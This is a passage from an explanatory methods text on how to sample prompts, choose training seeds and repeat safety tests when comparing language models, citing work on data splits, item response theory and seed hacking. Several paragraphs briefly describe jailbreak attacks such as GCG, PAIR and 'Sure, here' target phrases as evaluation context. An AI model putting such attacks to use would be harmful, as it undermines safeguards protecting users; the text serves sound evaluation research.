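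Scores were slightly higher on the random splits than on the standard one. Gorman and Bedrick attribute this to randomising single sentences, which put sentences from the same article in both the training and test sets. In the standard split, the word "asbestos" occurs fifteen times in a single training article and once in the test set, and a random split would rarely produce such a mismatch.

Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues argued in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) that this makes random splits too easy. On seven language tasks, they compared scores from several kinds of split with scores on new samples from similar sources, such as another news agency's articles or the next day's tweets. One split put the longest 10% or so of sentences in the test set. Another, which they called adversarial, used the nearest neighbours of a randomly chosen sentence as the test set, so the test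 data formed a cluster unlike the training data.

Random splits usually gave scores that were too high. In one task, a program that detected whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped made 81% fewer errors than random guessing on random splits, but 45% fewer on new books. The deliberately shifted splits gave scores closer to those on new data on average, but even the adversarial splits gave scores that were too high on four of the seven tasks. The ranking of systems could also change. Removing one component from a part-of-speech tagger lowered its score from 0.962 to 0.952 on random splits but raised it from 0.927 to 0.930 on the new sample. Redrawing the random split would not have revealed this, because every redraw came from the same articles.

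Much of the dispute is about which quantity to estimate. Random splits estimate how two systems compare on more data of the same kind, and they show whether a lead depends on one lucky split. Søgaard and colleagues wanted to know how systems compare on the data users will bring later. They recommended several independently collected test sets, or shifted splits when new data are not available. This advice fits safety tests well because safety testers usually care about future attackers.

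Developers who train models to resist attacks face the same problem. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) describes R2D2, a defence trained against an attack that pushes the model towards a fixed opening phrase. R2D2 resists fairly well when other attacks aim for the same phrases, but it remains vulnerable to PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the prompt. A random split of prompts within one dataset would put the same phrases on both sides and so make R2D2 look safer than it is.

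### How much the luck of the split matters

Raste, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms*, measured the effects of the split and the training seed separately. They used four tabular datasets (mortgage defaults, telescope signals, bicycle rentals and house prices), two neural networks and three methods based on decision trees. For each combination of dataset and method, they first kept the training seed fixed and tried 50 *data seeds*, which determine which rows go into the training and test sets. They then kept the data seed fixed and tried 50 training seeds.

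In all 20 combinations, the range between the best and worst score was wider across data seeds than across training seeds, by a factor of 1.3 to 16. Neural networks were more sensitive to the training seed than the tree-based methods were, as expected from their random initial weights. The result agrees with *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*. However, changing the data seed changes both the training rows and the test rows, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the variation came from the test set alone.

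On the house-price data, two of the tree-based methods had median errors of 0.205 and 0.211. Changing the data seed alone could move either method's error by 0.041, so two teams with different splits could easily rank the methods in opposite orders. But a given split tends to raise or lower the errors of all the methods together. On the bicycle data, data seeds 2, 4 and 7 gave the lowest errors for every method in a side-by-side comparison, and data seed 5 gave the highest. Raste and colleagues therefore advise using the same training and test sets for all the methods being compared.

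### Drawing many subsets and keeping the most typical one

A group with 5,000 prompts and money for 400 could pick the 400 at random. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, propose a method called BestRand that draws many random subsets and keeps the most typical one. It uses *probe models*, which the testers run in advance only to help choose items. With the default settings, the group would take the following steps.

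1. Draw a pool of 1,600 prompts at random, four times the number it needs, and run five probe models on all of them.
2. Calculate each probe's average score over the pool. These five averages are the reference.
3. Draw 128 random subsets of 400 prompts from the pool. For each one, calculate the five probes' averages and add up their squared distances from the reference.
4. Keep the subset with the smallest total and test every model on it.

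The third step only averages scores that the group already has, so the number of draws costs almost nothing.

Ling and colleagues explain the method with a model of the error. Suppose a bank has N items, the subset has k, each model's scores vary across items with standard deviation σ, and any two models' scores have correlation ρ. The difference between a single model's score on the subset and its score on the full bank has standard deviation c·σ, where c = √((N−k)/(k(N−1))). For N = 5,000, k = 400 and an unsafe-response rate of 10%, this standard deviation is 1.44 percentage points.

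Part of this error is common to all models, because a subset that happens to contain harder prompts makes every model look worse. The average error over M models has standard deviation

s = c·σ·√(ρ + (1−ρ)/M).

With ρ = 0.5 and ten models, s is 1.07 points, so about 6% of random subsets shift the average score by more than two points. Testing more models hardly helps, since s can't fall below c·σ·√ρ, or 1.02 points here. Most random subsets are good, but a few are bad for all the models, and BestRand is meant to avoid those. If the probes explain a share R² of the variation in difficulty between items, perfect matching would multiply s by √(1−R²), reducing it to about 0.7 points for R² = 0.6.

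Ling and colleagues tried the method on 70 benchmarks (44 with text, 16 with images and 10 with agents), keeping between 2% and 50% of the items. They used five models as probes on each benchmark and measured the error on up to 20 others, as the absolute gap between a model's score on the subset and its score on the whole benchmark. They repeated BestRand and plain random sampling 10,000 times each. With 20% of the items, BestRand reduced the average error on text benchmarks from 2.11 to 1.73 points, and on agent benchmarks from 3.65 to 3.14. None of the 70 benchmarks is a general test of whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests, though one, CyberSecEval 2, covers cybersecurity.

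The gain is modest. By the formula for c, a random sample of about 27% of the items would be as accurate on the text benchmarks as BestRand with 20%. To save those seven percentage points per tested model, the testers have to run five probes on 80% of the benchmark, which takes as many responses as four full tests. If probe responses count the same as any others, BestRand reduces the total only after about 55 tested models. For the group with 5,000 prompts and only two models to compare, the probes need 8,000 responses and the test itself 800. Running both models on all 5,000 prompts would take 10,000 responses and avoid sampling items altogether. BestRand therefore makes most sense for a leaderboard that many developers will use, or where the probe responses already exist.

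### How BestRand differs from rerandomisation

BestRand resembles Morgan and Rubin's rerandomisation but uses probe scores in place of covariates. Ling and colleagues cite Morgan and Rubin among earlier work on balance. BestRand keeps the best of 128 draws, which is close to the limit of 100 that Banerjee and colleagues suggested for allocations.

BestRand lacks the symmetry condition that keeps a rerandomised estimate unbiased, because a subset of 400 prompts from a pool of 1,600 can't be swapped with the 1,200 left out. Suppose a pool has three prompts, which a single probe scores 0, 0.4 and 0.8 for severity, and the tester wants one of them. The pool's average is 0.4, so the search will almost always return the middle prompt. If the tested model responds unsafely only to the third prompt, its true rate of unsafe responses is one in three, but the test will nearly always show zero.

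Larger pools make such a bias small. Ling and colleagues show that it is zero if the imbalances follow a joint normal distribution, but acknowledge that this gives no exact guarantee for every tested model. A tester who wants an exact guarantee could draw a pool exactly twice the size of the subset. The other half of the pool then differs from the reference by the same amount as the subset, in the opposite direction. The search is equally likely to select either half, so the errors cancel on average for any model. The drawback is that the pool is smaller, which makes its average a less accurate reference.

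Suppose that model A, one of the two models under comparison, is also a probe. The search then tends to pick subsets on which A's score is close to its pool average. This makes A's score more precise than B's, so a standard error that treats them alike will be wrong. The selection doesn't systematically inflate A's score. Using a subset also discards most of A's 1,600 responses, and A's score on all of them is more reliable than its score on any 400. The tester would do better to run B on the same 1,600 prompts and report that comparison.

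Using a close relative of A as a probe, such as an earlier version, has a weaker form of the same effect, because it gives the tester a preview of how A will probably do. Someone who tries several groups of probes and keeps the subset on which A's relative looks safest is indirectly doing best-of-K reporting. Ling and colleagues kept the probes separate from the tested models throughout. In a further experiment they took the probes from different model families, and BestRand still reduced the error from 1.97 points to 1.70, so testers lose little accuracy by choosing unrelated probes. The probes should also fail sometimes. In a safety test, a probe that refuses every prompt has the same score on every subset, so it doesn't help the tester choose between them.

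### Accurate scores and accurate differences

A subset can estimate each model's score well without estimating the difference between two models any better. In the error model above, the error that all models share cancels when the tester subtracts one score from the other. The error of the difference is therefore c·σ·√(2(1−ρ)), which is 1.44 points when ρ = 0.5. If BestRand removed the shared error completely, it would reduce the error of each score from 1.44 points to 1.02 but leave the error of the difference at 1.44.

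This calculation assumes that all models are equally similar to one another, but real models have different weaknesses. If A is weak on chemistry prompts and B on fraud prompts, a subset with too much chemistry makes A look worse than B. Matching the subset to probes that share these weaknesses would help. Drawing the right number of prompts from each topic would also help, and needs no probes. Ling and colleagues focus on the error of single scores because the leading methods generally preserve the ranking of models well. To compare two similar models, testers need to know the error of the difference between their scores, and they should check it directly on pairs of models whose full results they already have.

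### Choosing the most informative prompts

BestRand looks for a typical subset. *Item response theory*, which comes from educational testing, looks for the items that best separate one candidate from another. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied it to six safety benchmarks. In their version, the probability that a model responds safely to an item is

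P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ−b))),

where θ is the model's overall level of safety, b is the item's difficulty and a is its *discrimination*, which measures how sharply the item separates safer models from less safe ones. They estimate a and b for every item from models that have already taken the whole test.

The *information* that an item gives about θ is a²·P·(1−P). When P is 0.5, an item with discrimination a = 2 gives 1 unit, and an item with a = 0.5 gives 0.0625, a sixteenth as much. A prompt that the model will almost certainly refuse gives very little information, whatever its discrimination.

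Spagliardi and colleagues used these values in two ways. The adaptive method starts with a guess at θ, gives the model the most informative item, updates the guess from the response and repeats. Each model therefore gets its own list of items. The fixed method builds one list for all models. The version of it that performed best on most of the benchmarks, Marginal Fisher, builds the list by repeatedly adding the item that most reduces the total standard error of θ over the calibration models.

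In each trial, they held out ten models at random, calibrated on the rest, and compared the ten models' ranking on the short list with their ranking on the full benchmark. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, and averaged it over 70 to 100 trials.

| Benchmark | Items in full | Items used | Adaptive | Fixed (Marginal Fisher) | Random |
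|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | about 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

On AIR-Bench, the adaptive method ranked models fairly well with six prompts, but with 38 prompts random choice was nearly as good, at 0.93 against 0.94. Random choice did slightly better than the adaptive method on HarmBench and far better on SafetyBench, where it reached 0.90 with about 556 items. One reason may be that only 29 models had been tested on SafetyBench. With ten held out, there were 19 models from which to estimate two values for each of more than 11,000 items.

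A rank correlation above 0.9 can still leave two particular models in the wrong order. If the ranking from the short list swapped first place with second, third with fourth and so on through all ten models, the correlation would still be 0.94. The held-out models were also chosen purely at random, which can put versions of the same model on both sides of the split. That would make the calibration seem to transfer better to unfamiliar models than it does.

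The short lists can rank models but can't directly give an unsafe-response rate. Items are most informative when a model is as likely to fail as to pass, so a model that responds unsafely to 10% of the full benchmark might do so on nearly half of the chosen items. When building fixed lists, Spagliardi and colleagues also discard items on which the calibration models hardly vary. This doesn't affect the ranking of those models, but a new model could be the first to fail on a discarded prompt that all the others refused. The researchers warn that the item values are specific to the set of models that produced them. They also warn that safety may not be a single trait, since a model can refuse direct requests well and still be easy to trick.

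Some methods choose datasets or prompts without using model results. Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, chose whole datasets by features such as size and statistical shape. One of their methods starts with the most unusual dataset and keeps adding the one farthest from those already chosen. For time-series classification, their best method needed five of 112 datasets to reach a rank correlation of 0.95 with the full ranking. For recommender systems, the gain over random choice was small and usually not significant. Ling and colleagues tested four methods that choose single prompts using only their text, and these generally had much larger errors than BestRand. Methods that select for variety probably include too many unusual prompts to give an accurate average.

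### Small and hand-picked sets of harmful prompts

Published comparisons of attacks and defences often use very few prompts. Beyer and colleagues report that harmful-prompt datasets usually contain 100 to 500 prompts, and list papers that used only 40, 50, 100 or 159. With 75 successful attacks on 150 prompts, the 95% interval for the attack success rate is 41.7% to 58.3%. If two papers each draw their own 50 prompts at random and both attacks succeed half the time, the difference between their reported rates has a standard error of 10 points, so a gap of 15 points could easily be due to chance.

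Researchers who test attacks on small sets have practical reasons. GCG, a widely used attack that searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply, needs 256,000 passes through the model for each prompt. Beyer and colleagues accept that 50 prompts can be enough to show a very large effect, but they object to each team picking its own 50, often without reporting how. A later team that wants a fair comparison then has to rerun every earlier method on its own selection, so the field as a whole uses more computing time than it saves.

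An undocumented selection may not be random either. Some researchers focus on harder prompts, and they often call a prompt hard because a particular model failed on it. Suppose models A and B both have an unsafe-response rate of 10%, and the variance per item again divides into 0.05 from prompts and 0.04 from sampling. A tester keeps the prompts on which A responded unsafely and collects new responses to them from both models. A's expected unsafe-response rate on these prompts is (0.1² + 0.05)/0.1, or 60%. If the two models' unsafe-response rates have a correlation of 0.5 across prompts, B's expected rate is (0.1² + 0.025)/0.1, or 35%. A looks 25 points worse than B even though they are equally safe overall, and a larger set of prompts chosen in the same way would show the same gap.

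Test items can favour a model even when nobody selects them based on results. Many attack datasets supply a target phrase with each prompt, nearly always beginning "Sure, here", and the attack is meant to make the model start its response that way. Beyer and colleagues point out that a model that normally agrees in different words is harder to push towards this phrase, so it looks more robust than it is. No balance criterion can correct this, because every item in the bank has the same fault.

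They propose that each new dataset come with a small fixed subset for development and that researchers use the full set for their main claims. They also want separate, predefined parts for safety training and for testing, and new held-out prompts at regular intervals, such as every quarter. They see a risk that reviewers will come to accept results on the small subset as sufficient.

### A procedure and a record

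A safety tester who can't afford the full set could combine this advice as follows.

1. Write down the estimand. A difference in unsafe-response rates calls for a representative subset, whereas a ranking of many models may justify item response theory.
2. Set aside some prompts for development, and put prompts that share a template or a source on the same side of the split.
3. Fix the number of prompts for each topic and draw them at random. Use probes only if many models will take the test or the probe responses already exist.
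4. If there are probes, take them from families outside the comparison, and fix the number of draws and the distance measure in advance.
5. Freeze the list of prompts before any of the compared models runs on them, and give every model the whole list.
6. Where possible, add a second set from a new source, and report its results separately.

The record should contain the version of the prompt bank, the identifiers of the chosen prompts, the code and seed that produced the draw, and every rule that excluded a prompt. If the testers used probes, it should also include the probes' names, their responses and the distance of every candidate subset from the reference, so that an outsider can repeat the search. If the testers drew more than one list, they should keep them all and give the reason for each redraw. If they publish a cryptographic hash of the list before the test, they can later prove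 that they didn't alter it, without revealing the prompts to developers who might train on them. They should separately record any prompt they delete after seeing results, because the results could have influenced that choice.

The test settings belong in the record too, because the same prompts can give very different attack success rates under different settings. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against one Llama model with several reasonable choices of prompt format, numerical precision and filter for permitted characters. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and it fell to 47% without a system message. They also compared two automatic judges on more than five million responses. The gap between the judges' verdicts varied by up to 24% from model to model, enough to reverse many comparisons on identical prompts.

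## Choosing random seeds in training

Even when the prompts are fixed, the result of a comparison depends on which training run produced the model. A developer who runs the same training recipe with ten seeds gets ten different models and has to decide which one to use and what to report. Picking the best of the ten is reasonable for deployment, but it distorts the answer for a researcher who wants to know whether one training method generally produces safer models than another.

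### Picking a model and comparing methods

Suppose the true unsafe-response rates of the ten models average 10%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The developer runs all ten on the same 400 prompts, called the *validation set*, and the part of the measurement error that differs between models has a standard deviation of 1 point. The lowest of the ten results then averages about 6.6%. The model that achieved it has a true rate of about 7.2% on average, so choosing it gives the developer a model about 2.8 points safer than the average run. But the 6.6% is too low, as the lowest of several noisy results tends to be. To get an unbiased estimate, the developer has to run the chosen model on a *test set* of prompts that played no part in the choice.

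If the ten models had been equally safe, the lowest validation result would have averaged 8.5%, while the chosen model's test result would have averaged 10%. The test set would have shown that the search had not found a safer model.

Now suppose a rival method produces models with the same spread of safety, but its developer trains only one. On average, that model's test result is 10%. Both test results are unbiased estimates of each model's safety, yet the first method looks 2.8 points safer than an equally safe one. Testing on new data corrects the chosen model's score, but it doesn't remove the advantage of choosing from ten models instead of one. A fair comparison of methods uses the average over all runs, or gives each method the same number of attempts and the same selection rule.

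The rule should also specify how to summarise each model's results. *The FID Lottery* (2026) describes an image generator trained with 25 seeds, with each trained version tested using ten sampling seeds. The training seed with the best average score did not have the best single score. A developer worried about persistent attackers might rank models by their worst run instead of their average, and should decide this before seeing any results.

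### Keeping validation and test data apart

A test set stays separate only as long as nobody acts on its results. If a developer sees a disappointing test result, trains five more seeds and tests again, the test set has become a second validation set. Choosing when to stop training needs the same care. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a study of refusal training, reports that further training can reduce refusals of harmless requests while increasing compliance with harmful ones, so it recommends measuring this trade-off and using it to choose the stopping point. A developer who saves the model after each of twelve passes through the data has twelve candidates and should use validation prompts to choose among them.

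Researchers with little data often can't spare a separate test set, so they use *cross-validation*. They divide the data into, say, five parts, called folds, and train five times, each time scoring the model on the fold left out. If they try ten settings this way and report the best score, that score tends to be too high because it was selected from ten. *Nested cross-validation* avoids this by choosing the setting in an inner loop and scoring the result in an outer loop, on data that wasn't used to make the choice.

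1. Set aside one of the five folds.
2. Run an ordinary cross-validation within the other four folds and choose the setting with the best score.
3. Train on all four folds with that setting, and score the model on the fold set aside.
4. Do the same for each of the other folds, and average the five scores.

Nested cross-validation with ten settings and five inner folds takes 255 training runs instead of 50. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, credits Varma and Simon with showing in 2006 that an unbiased estimate after model selection requires this nesting. In 2010, Cawley and Talbot derived the size of the bias without nesting. It grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of settings and shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

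The second and third steps change when the researcher is choosing a seed. A learning rate that works on part of the data will probably work on slightly more of it, but the same seed with different data gives a different model, which may not perform as well. The researcher should therefore divide the four folds once into a training and a validation part, train ten models, and keep the best model rather than its seed number. The outer loop then estimates how well the rule "train ten and keep the best" works on average. A developer who does not use the test prompts in training can skip the loops and divide the prompts once.

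Nesting removes the selection bias but doesn't fix the error bars. Roth found that nominal 95% intervals from ordinary cross-validation contained the score on a large held-out set only about 55% of the time. The five models share most of their training data, but the usual formula treats them as independent.

### Safe and risky uses of seeds

In an opinion piece, Bethard identifies three safe and two risky uses of training seeds in language-processing research. Bethard searched a large archive of the field's papers in June 2021, read 85 that mentioned seeds for neural networks, and assigned each to one of the five uses.

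| Use of seeds | Bethard's verdict | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Train several models and keep the best on validation data | Safe | 12 |
| Train several models and let them vote | Safe | 13 |
| Measure how sensitive a method is to its seed | Safe | 12 |
| Use one fixed seed throughout | Risky | 24 |
| Compare methods by varying only the seed | Risky | 24 |

Of the 85 papers, 48 fell into a risky category. The true share was probably higher, because the search missed papers that never mention a seed, and many of those probably used a single fixed seed.

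Researchers often say they fix the seed so that others can reproduce the result. Bethard replies that some software gives different results from the same seed, especially on GPUs. Using a single seed may also lead researchers to underestimate what a method can do.

His objection to the last use in the table is more surprising, since many methodologists recommend that use. He argues that if researchers want to compare the best model each method can produce, varying the seed only produces many inferior ones. If they want to compare the methods in general, he argues, they should also vary the learning rate and every other setting, because seeds alone cover a small and biased subset of the possibilities.

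Whether this second argument applies depends on the estimand. Varying only the seed is the right experiment for a claim about a published recipe that other people will run with the settings as given, because the claim concerns exactly the models that different seeds produce. Testing a claim that one approach beats another under any sensible settings requires the wider variation Bethard asks for.

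Bethard suggests comparing the best models by tuning the seed and then recalculating the scores on many resampled versions of the test set. This shows whether one chosen model beats another on similar test data, but not whether the same method would win again after retraining, because the resampling uses only one trained model from each method.

### Is a seed just another hyperparameter?

Bethard's advice is based on treating the seed as a *hyperparameter*, a setting that a developer chooses before training. Developers tune the learning rate on validation data and report the result for the best value, so they could reasonably do the same with the seed.

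By 2021 researchers knew that seeds could change scores, but few had tried many. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small image classifier with 10,000 seeds on CIFAR-10, a standard set of labelled pictures. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The worst seed reached 89.01% and the best 90.83%, a gap that many in computer vision would have accepted as a publishable improvement. On the larger ImageNet dataset, where all runs began from the same pretrained model, the best and worst of 50 seeds differed by about half a point.

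The spread in accuracy across seeds doesn't by itself establish Picard's conclusion that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. The expected maximum of 10,000 draws from a normal distribution with his mean and standard deviation is about 90.9%, so his best seed did no better than would be expected by chance.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, tested whether some seeds give better models by training 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 and splitting the 10,000 test images into two halves. If some seeds were better, networks that did well on the first half should also have done well on the second. After full training, the top quarter of networks on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, compared with an estimated 0.27 points on the first half, using a normal approximation. Choosing a seed by its test score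 would therefore have raised the reported score without producing a better model.

Jordan explains this by the way the errors occur. Some images are borderline, and each network gets them right or wrong almost independently of how it does on other images. If image i is misclassified in a share ε_i of runs, independent errors give the accuracy a variance over runs of

(1/n²) Σ ε_i(1−ε_i).

For the fully trained networks, this formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. The runs therefore differ in which borderline images they classify correctly, but their accuracy on a very large test set would hardly differ.

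There are three exceptions. With only four passes through the training data, the standard deviation was 0.56 points and the formula predicted 0.22, so short training did produce better and worse models. So did fine-tuning BERT-large, a language model known for unstable training, but not fine-tuning its smaller version, BERT-base. In 2020, Dodge and colleagues had improved results by fine-tuning many times and keeping the best run, and Jordan agrees that this is sensible for BERT-large. The third exception is a test set that differs in kind from the training data. Many safety tests are like this, because a developer may train a model on ordinary instructions or one set of harmful requests and then test it on a different set of harmful requests.

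A seed can be worth tuning when training is unstable or the test data differ from the training data. But unlike a good learning rate, a good seed generally doesn't help other people who use the method on their own data. A company can deploy the model from its luckiest seed, but somebody who adopts the method has to try seeds again.

Choosing the seed is also a problem in differentially private training, which adds random noise so that the finished model reveals little about any one person's data. Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning*, point out that the seed determines this noise. If developers fix the seed or select it by a rule an attacker can work out, the attacker can learn something about the noise and the privacy guarantee fails.

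Researchers can also search for a lucky seed without meaning to. Picard observes that they usually adjust a model many times by trial and error, and that each retraining changes the random outcome even when the adjustment does nothing useful. Summers and Dinneen found, and Jordan partly replicated, that changing a single bit in the starting weights can produce as much disagreement between two networks as changing the seed. Someone who tries thirty useless adjustments and keeps the best has in effect tried thirty seeds. Reviewers may then select for luck again, because major computer-vision conferences receive more than 10,000 submissions a year and those reporting the highest scores are more likely to be accepted. Picard claims only that many results are probably overstated, not that recent methods fail to work.

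### How much the best seed raises a score

Roth measured the inflation on 2,047 tabular datasets, with a median of about 1,900 rows. In each dataset, a model predicts which of two classes a row belongs to, such as whether a borrower defaults. Roth ran five-fold cross-validation twice, once correctly and once with one deliberate mistake, and took the difference in AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, and it ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking.

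Reporting the best of ten seeds instead of their average raised AUC by a mean of 0.045, and AUC rose on 92% of the datasets. Choosing the best of ten model configurations by their test scores raised it by 0.040. Standardising the data before splitting them, a mistake that textbooks often warn about, had almost no effect.

A second experiment varied the number of seeds. For random forests, which average many randomised decision trees, the increase was 0.012 with five seeds, 0.016 with ten, 0.021 with 25, 0.024 with 50 and 0.026 with 100. For logistic regression it was always zero, because the fitting procedure reaches the same solution whatever the seed. Roth fits a logarithmic curve to the random-forest figures, but the normal approximation for the best of K draws, with a standard deviation of 0.0105, gives the same figures.

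The two experiments disagree at ten seeds, where one gives 0.045 and the other 0.016. Roth describes both as the effect at the median dataset size and doesn't explain the difference. The larger figure would need a standard deviation between seeds of about 0.029, nearly three times what the smaller figure implies. The raw results are not yet public, so outsiders can't check whether the experiments differed in their algorithm or in what the seed controlled. The smaller figure is safer to use because Roth names the algorithm behind it and the results follow a regular pattern across five different seed counts.

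Roth also reports that seed inflation vanishes by 5,000 rows. In subsamples of larger datasets, the best of ten seeds added 0.137 at 50 rows, 0.060 at 500, 0.059 at 2,000, 0.007 at 5,000 and 0.005 at 10,000. Roth attributes the decline to random error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the figures don't fit that rule. Inflation should have halved between 500 and 2,000 rows, then fallen by about a third by 5,000. Instead, it hardly changed at first and then fell by nearly nine-tenths. Part of that drop may come from a change of datasets, since the figures up to 2,000 rows average over 239 datasets and the later ones over 152, all with at least 10,000 rows. The inflation was clearly small on the large datasets, but 5,000 rows isn't an established threshold.

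Choosing among configurations still raised AUC by 0.035 at 100,000 rows, compared with 0.003 for seeds. Roth attributes most of the remaining gain to real differences, since a random forest may suit a dataset better than logistic regression. This fits Jordan's finding that seeds mostly don't produce better models. However, Roth assumed that seeds don't when separating luck from real differences, and did not measure it.

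None of these experiments used neural networks, text or images, so it is untested whether the effects are as large for language models. A typical safety test has a few hundred prompts, well within the range where Roth found large effects. But safety tests measure the rate of unsafe responses rather than AUC, and language models vary between runs for different reasons than the models in these experiments.

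### Seed hacking

Bao and Bindschaedler simulated a researcher who picks seeds to make a worthless method look good, a practice they call *seed hacking*. They fine-tuned an image classifier 500 times with different seeds, with and without differential privacy. In each simulated study, they drew ten of the 500 runs at random and labelled the best three as the "proposed method". They drew three more at random for the "baseline". Both sets came from the same training procedure, so any apparent improvement was false.

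Each study was judged in two ways. The first is a common informal rule, under which the new method wins if its mean minus its standard deviation exceeds the baseline's mean plus the baseline's standard deviation. The second is a *paired t-test* at the 5% significance level, which compares the average difference between matched runs with the variation in those differences. The table shows how many of 1,000 studies found a false improvement. A lower privacy budget means more noise in training.

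| Training | Standard-deviation rule | Paired t-test |
|---|---|---|
| Not private | 345 | 141 |
| Privacy budget 8 | 357 | 153 |
| Privacy budget 4 | 382 | 174 |
| Privacy budget 1 | 397 | 186 |
| Privacy budget 0.5 | 402 | 191 |

Without seed hacking, Bao and Bindschaedler would expect about 50 false improvements per 1,000 studies, the t-test's nominal rate. Seed hacking raised the t-test's false-discovery rate from about 5% to between 14% and 19%. The standard-deviation rule, which has no nominal rate, was wrong in 35% to 40% of studies. It does especially badly because the best three of ten runs have similar scores, so picking them reduces the standard deviation as well as raising the mean.

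The false improvements were tiny. The best three of ten draws from a normal distribution average about 1.07 standard deviations above the mean, which here is about 0.25 points of accuracy at the lowest privacy budget and 0.02 points without privacy. A reader who ignored differences too small to matter would have dismissed nearly all of these improvements. Accuracy varies much more across seeds when models are trained from scratch. At a privacy budget of 8, the standard deviation was 0.93 points, so choosing the best three of ten seeds would add about one point.

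### Comparing two safety-training methods with few runs

A model's safety after fine-tuning can vary a good deal between seeds. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small language models on two harmless instruction datasets, five times each with different seeds. They measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each model fulfilled. Fine-tuning made the models substantially less safe in every case, so a single run would have shown this effect. But in the most extreme case, a model trained on the same data for the same time fulfilled 73% or 82% of the requests, depending on the seed.

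By Jordan's formula, if errors on different prompts were independent across runs, the standard deviation over runs would be at most 2.0 points, even counting the randomness in responses. Five runs would then typically span less than 5 points. The 9-point gap suggests that the seeds produced models that really differed in safety, as Jordan's exception for unfamiliar test data would predict. This gap probably overstates the usual variation, though, because Fraser and colleagues singled it out as the largest among many combinations of model, dataset and training length.

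*Safety for Whom?* found smaller differences when it compared two seeds for each of three refusal-training recipes. The unsafe-response rate differed by at most 2.3 points between seeds, while the rate of refusing harmless requests differed by up to 8 points. The main effects of the training data were much larger, and the study warns against treating small differences as stable. A developer who picks the seed with the fewest unsafe responses should therefore also check whether that model refuses too many harmless requests.

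With one run per method, even the direction of a method's effect can be wrong. *Phantom Gains* (2026) tested a method that trains a model on its own majority answers. With the first seed, the model learned to solve 20 of 175 problems and lost 11 it had previously solved. With the other two seeds, it gained 19 and 18 but lost 29 and 24. A second method in the same study gained more than it lost with all three seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* points out that comparing two recipes on one run each assumes that a second run of the same recipe would give the same score.

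Suppose that results for each of two safety-training methods vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, which is within the range these studies suggest. The difference between the methods then has a standard error of 4.2 points with one run each, 2.4 with three and 1.9 with five.

By Bao and Bindschaedler's rule of thumb, detecting a real difference 80% of the time takes 16/d² runs per method, where d is the difference divided by the standard deviation between runs. If the standard deviation is 3 points, a 6-point difference needs about four runs per method and a 3-point difference needs 16. The four-run figure is slightly higher in practice because the developer also has to estimate the standard deviation. Few developers can afford 16 runs of a large model, so they often can't tell whether a new method is 3 points safer.

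When money is short, dividing the training runs evenly between the two methods usually gives a more precise comparison. With six runs, a three-three split gives a standard error of 2.4 points for the difference between the methods, while five runs of the new method and one of the old give 3.3. Developers tend to run their own method more often, so retraining the baseline would usually help more than another run of the new method. If they also report the best of their five runs against the baseline's only run, the new method looks 3.5 points safer on average even if the two are equally safe.

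Very small numbers of runs limit what any test can show. With three runs per method, there are 20 ways to divide the six results into two groups of three, so an exact two-sided test gives p = 0.10 even if all three runs of one method beat all three of the other. With four runs per method, p can reach 0.03. Two runs of a single method give a very imprecise estimate of the standard deviation, with a 95% interval from less than half the calculated value to about 32 times that value. Pooling three recipes with two runs each narrows the interval to between 0.6 and 3.7 times the calculated value, but this assumes that all three vary equally, and *Safety for Whom?* found that its recipes did not.

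Giving both methods the same seed doesn't make up for missing runs. If the methods use different data or take different training steps, the two runs soon diverge, and the shared seed removes little of the variation. Testing both methods on the same prompts still helps.

Before training, the developer should fix the number of runs, the stopping rule and the grounds for discarding a run, such as a crash. Afterwards, they should report every run. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) observes that recent papers in its field give only the average over seeds, which hides how much the scores varied between runs. Picard asks researchers to report the average, standard deviation, minimum and maximum. With three or four runs, a developer can simply list all the scores.

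If the budget allows only one run of each method, the developer can still compare the two resulting models and deploy the safer one. To make a claim about the methods, they would have to use an estimate of run-to-run variation from similar training, disclose that they did so, and treat any difference of a few points as unresolved.

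## Repeating a safety test

Once a developer has picked a model to release, training seeds no longer matter, but testing that model again on the same prompts will still give a slightly different result. The model will comply with a few requests it refused the first time and refuse a few it answered. Repeating the test shows how much of a result is due to chance. Testers who repeat it also have to decide whether they want to find out how often the model responds unsafely or whether it ever does.

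### Why one prompt can get different responses

A language model writes its response one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program draws one at random. These probabilities depend on the prompt and everything written so far, so an early token influences the rest of the response. A response that happens to open with an apology will probably continue as a refusal.

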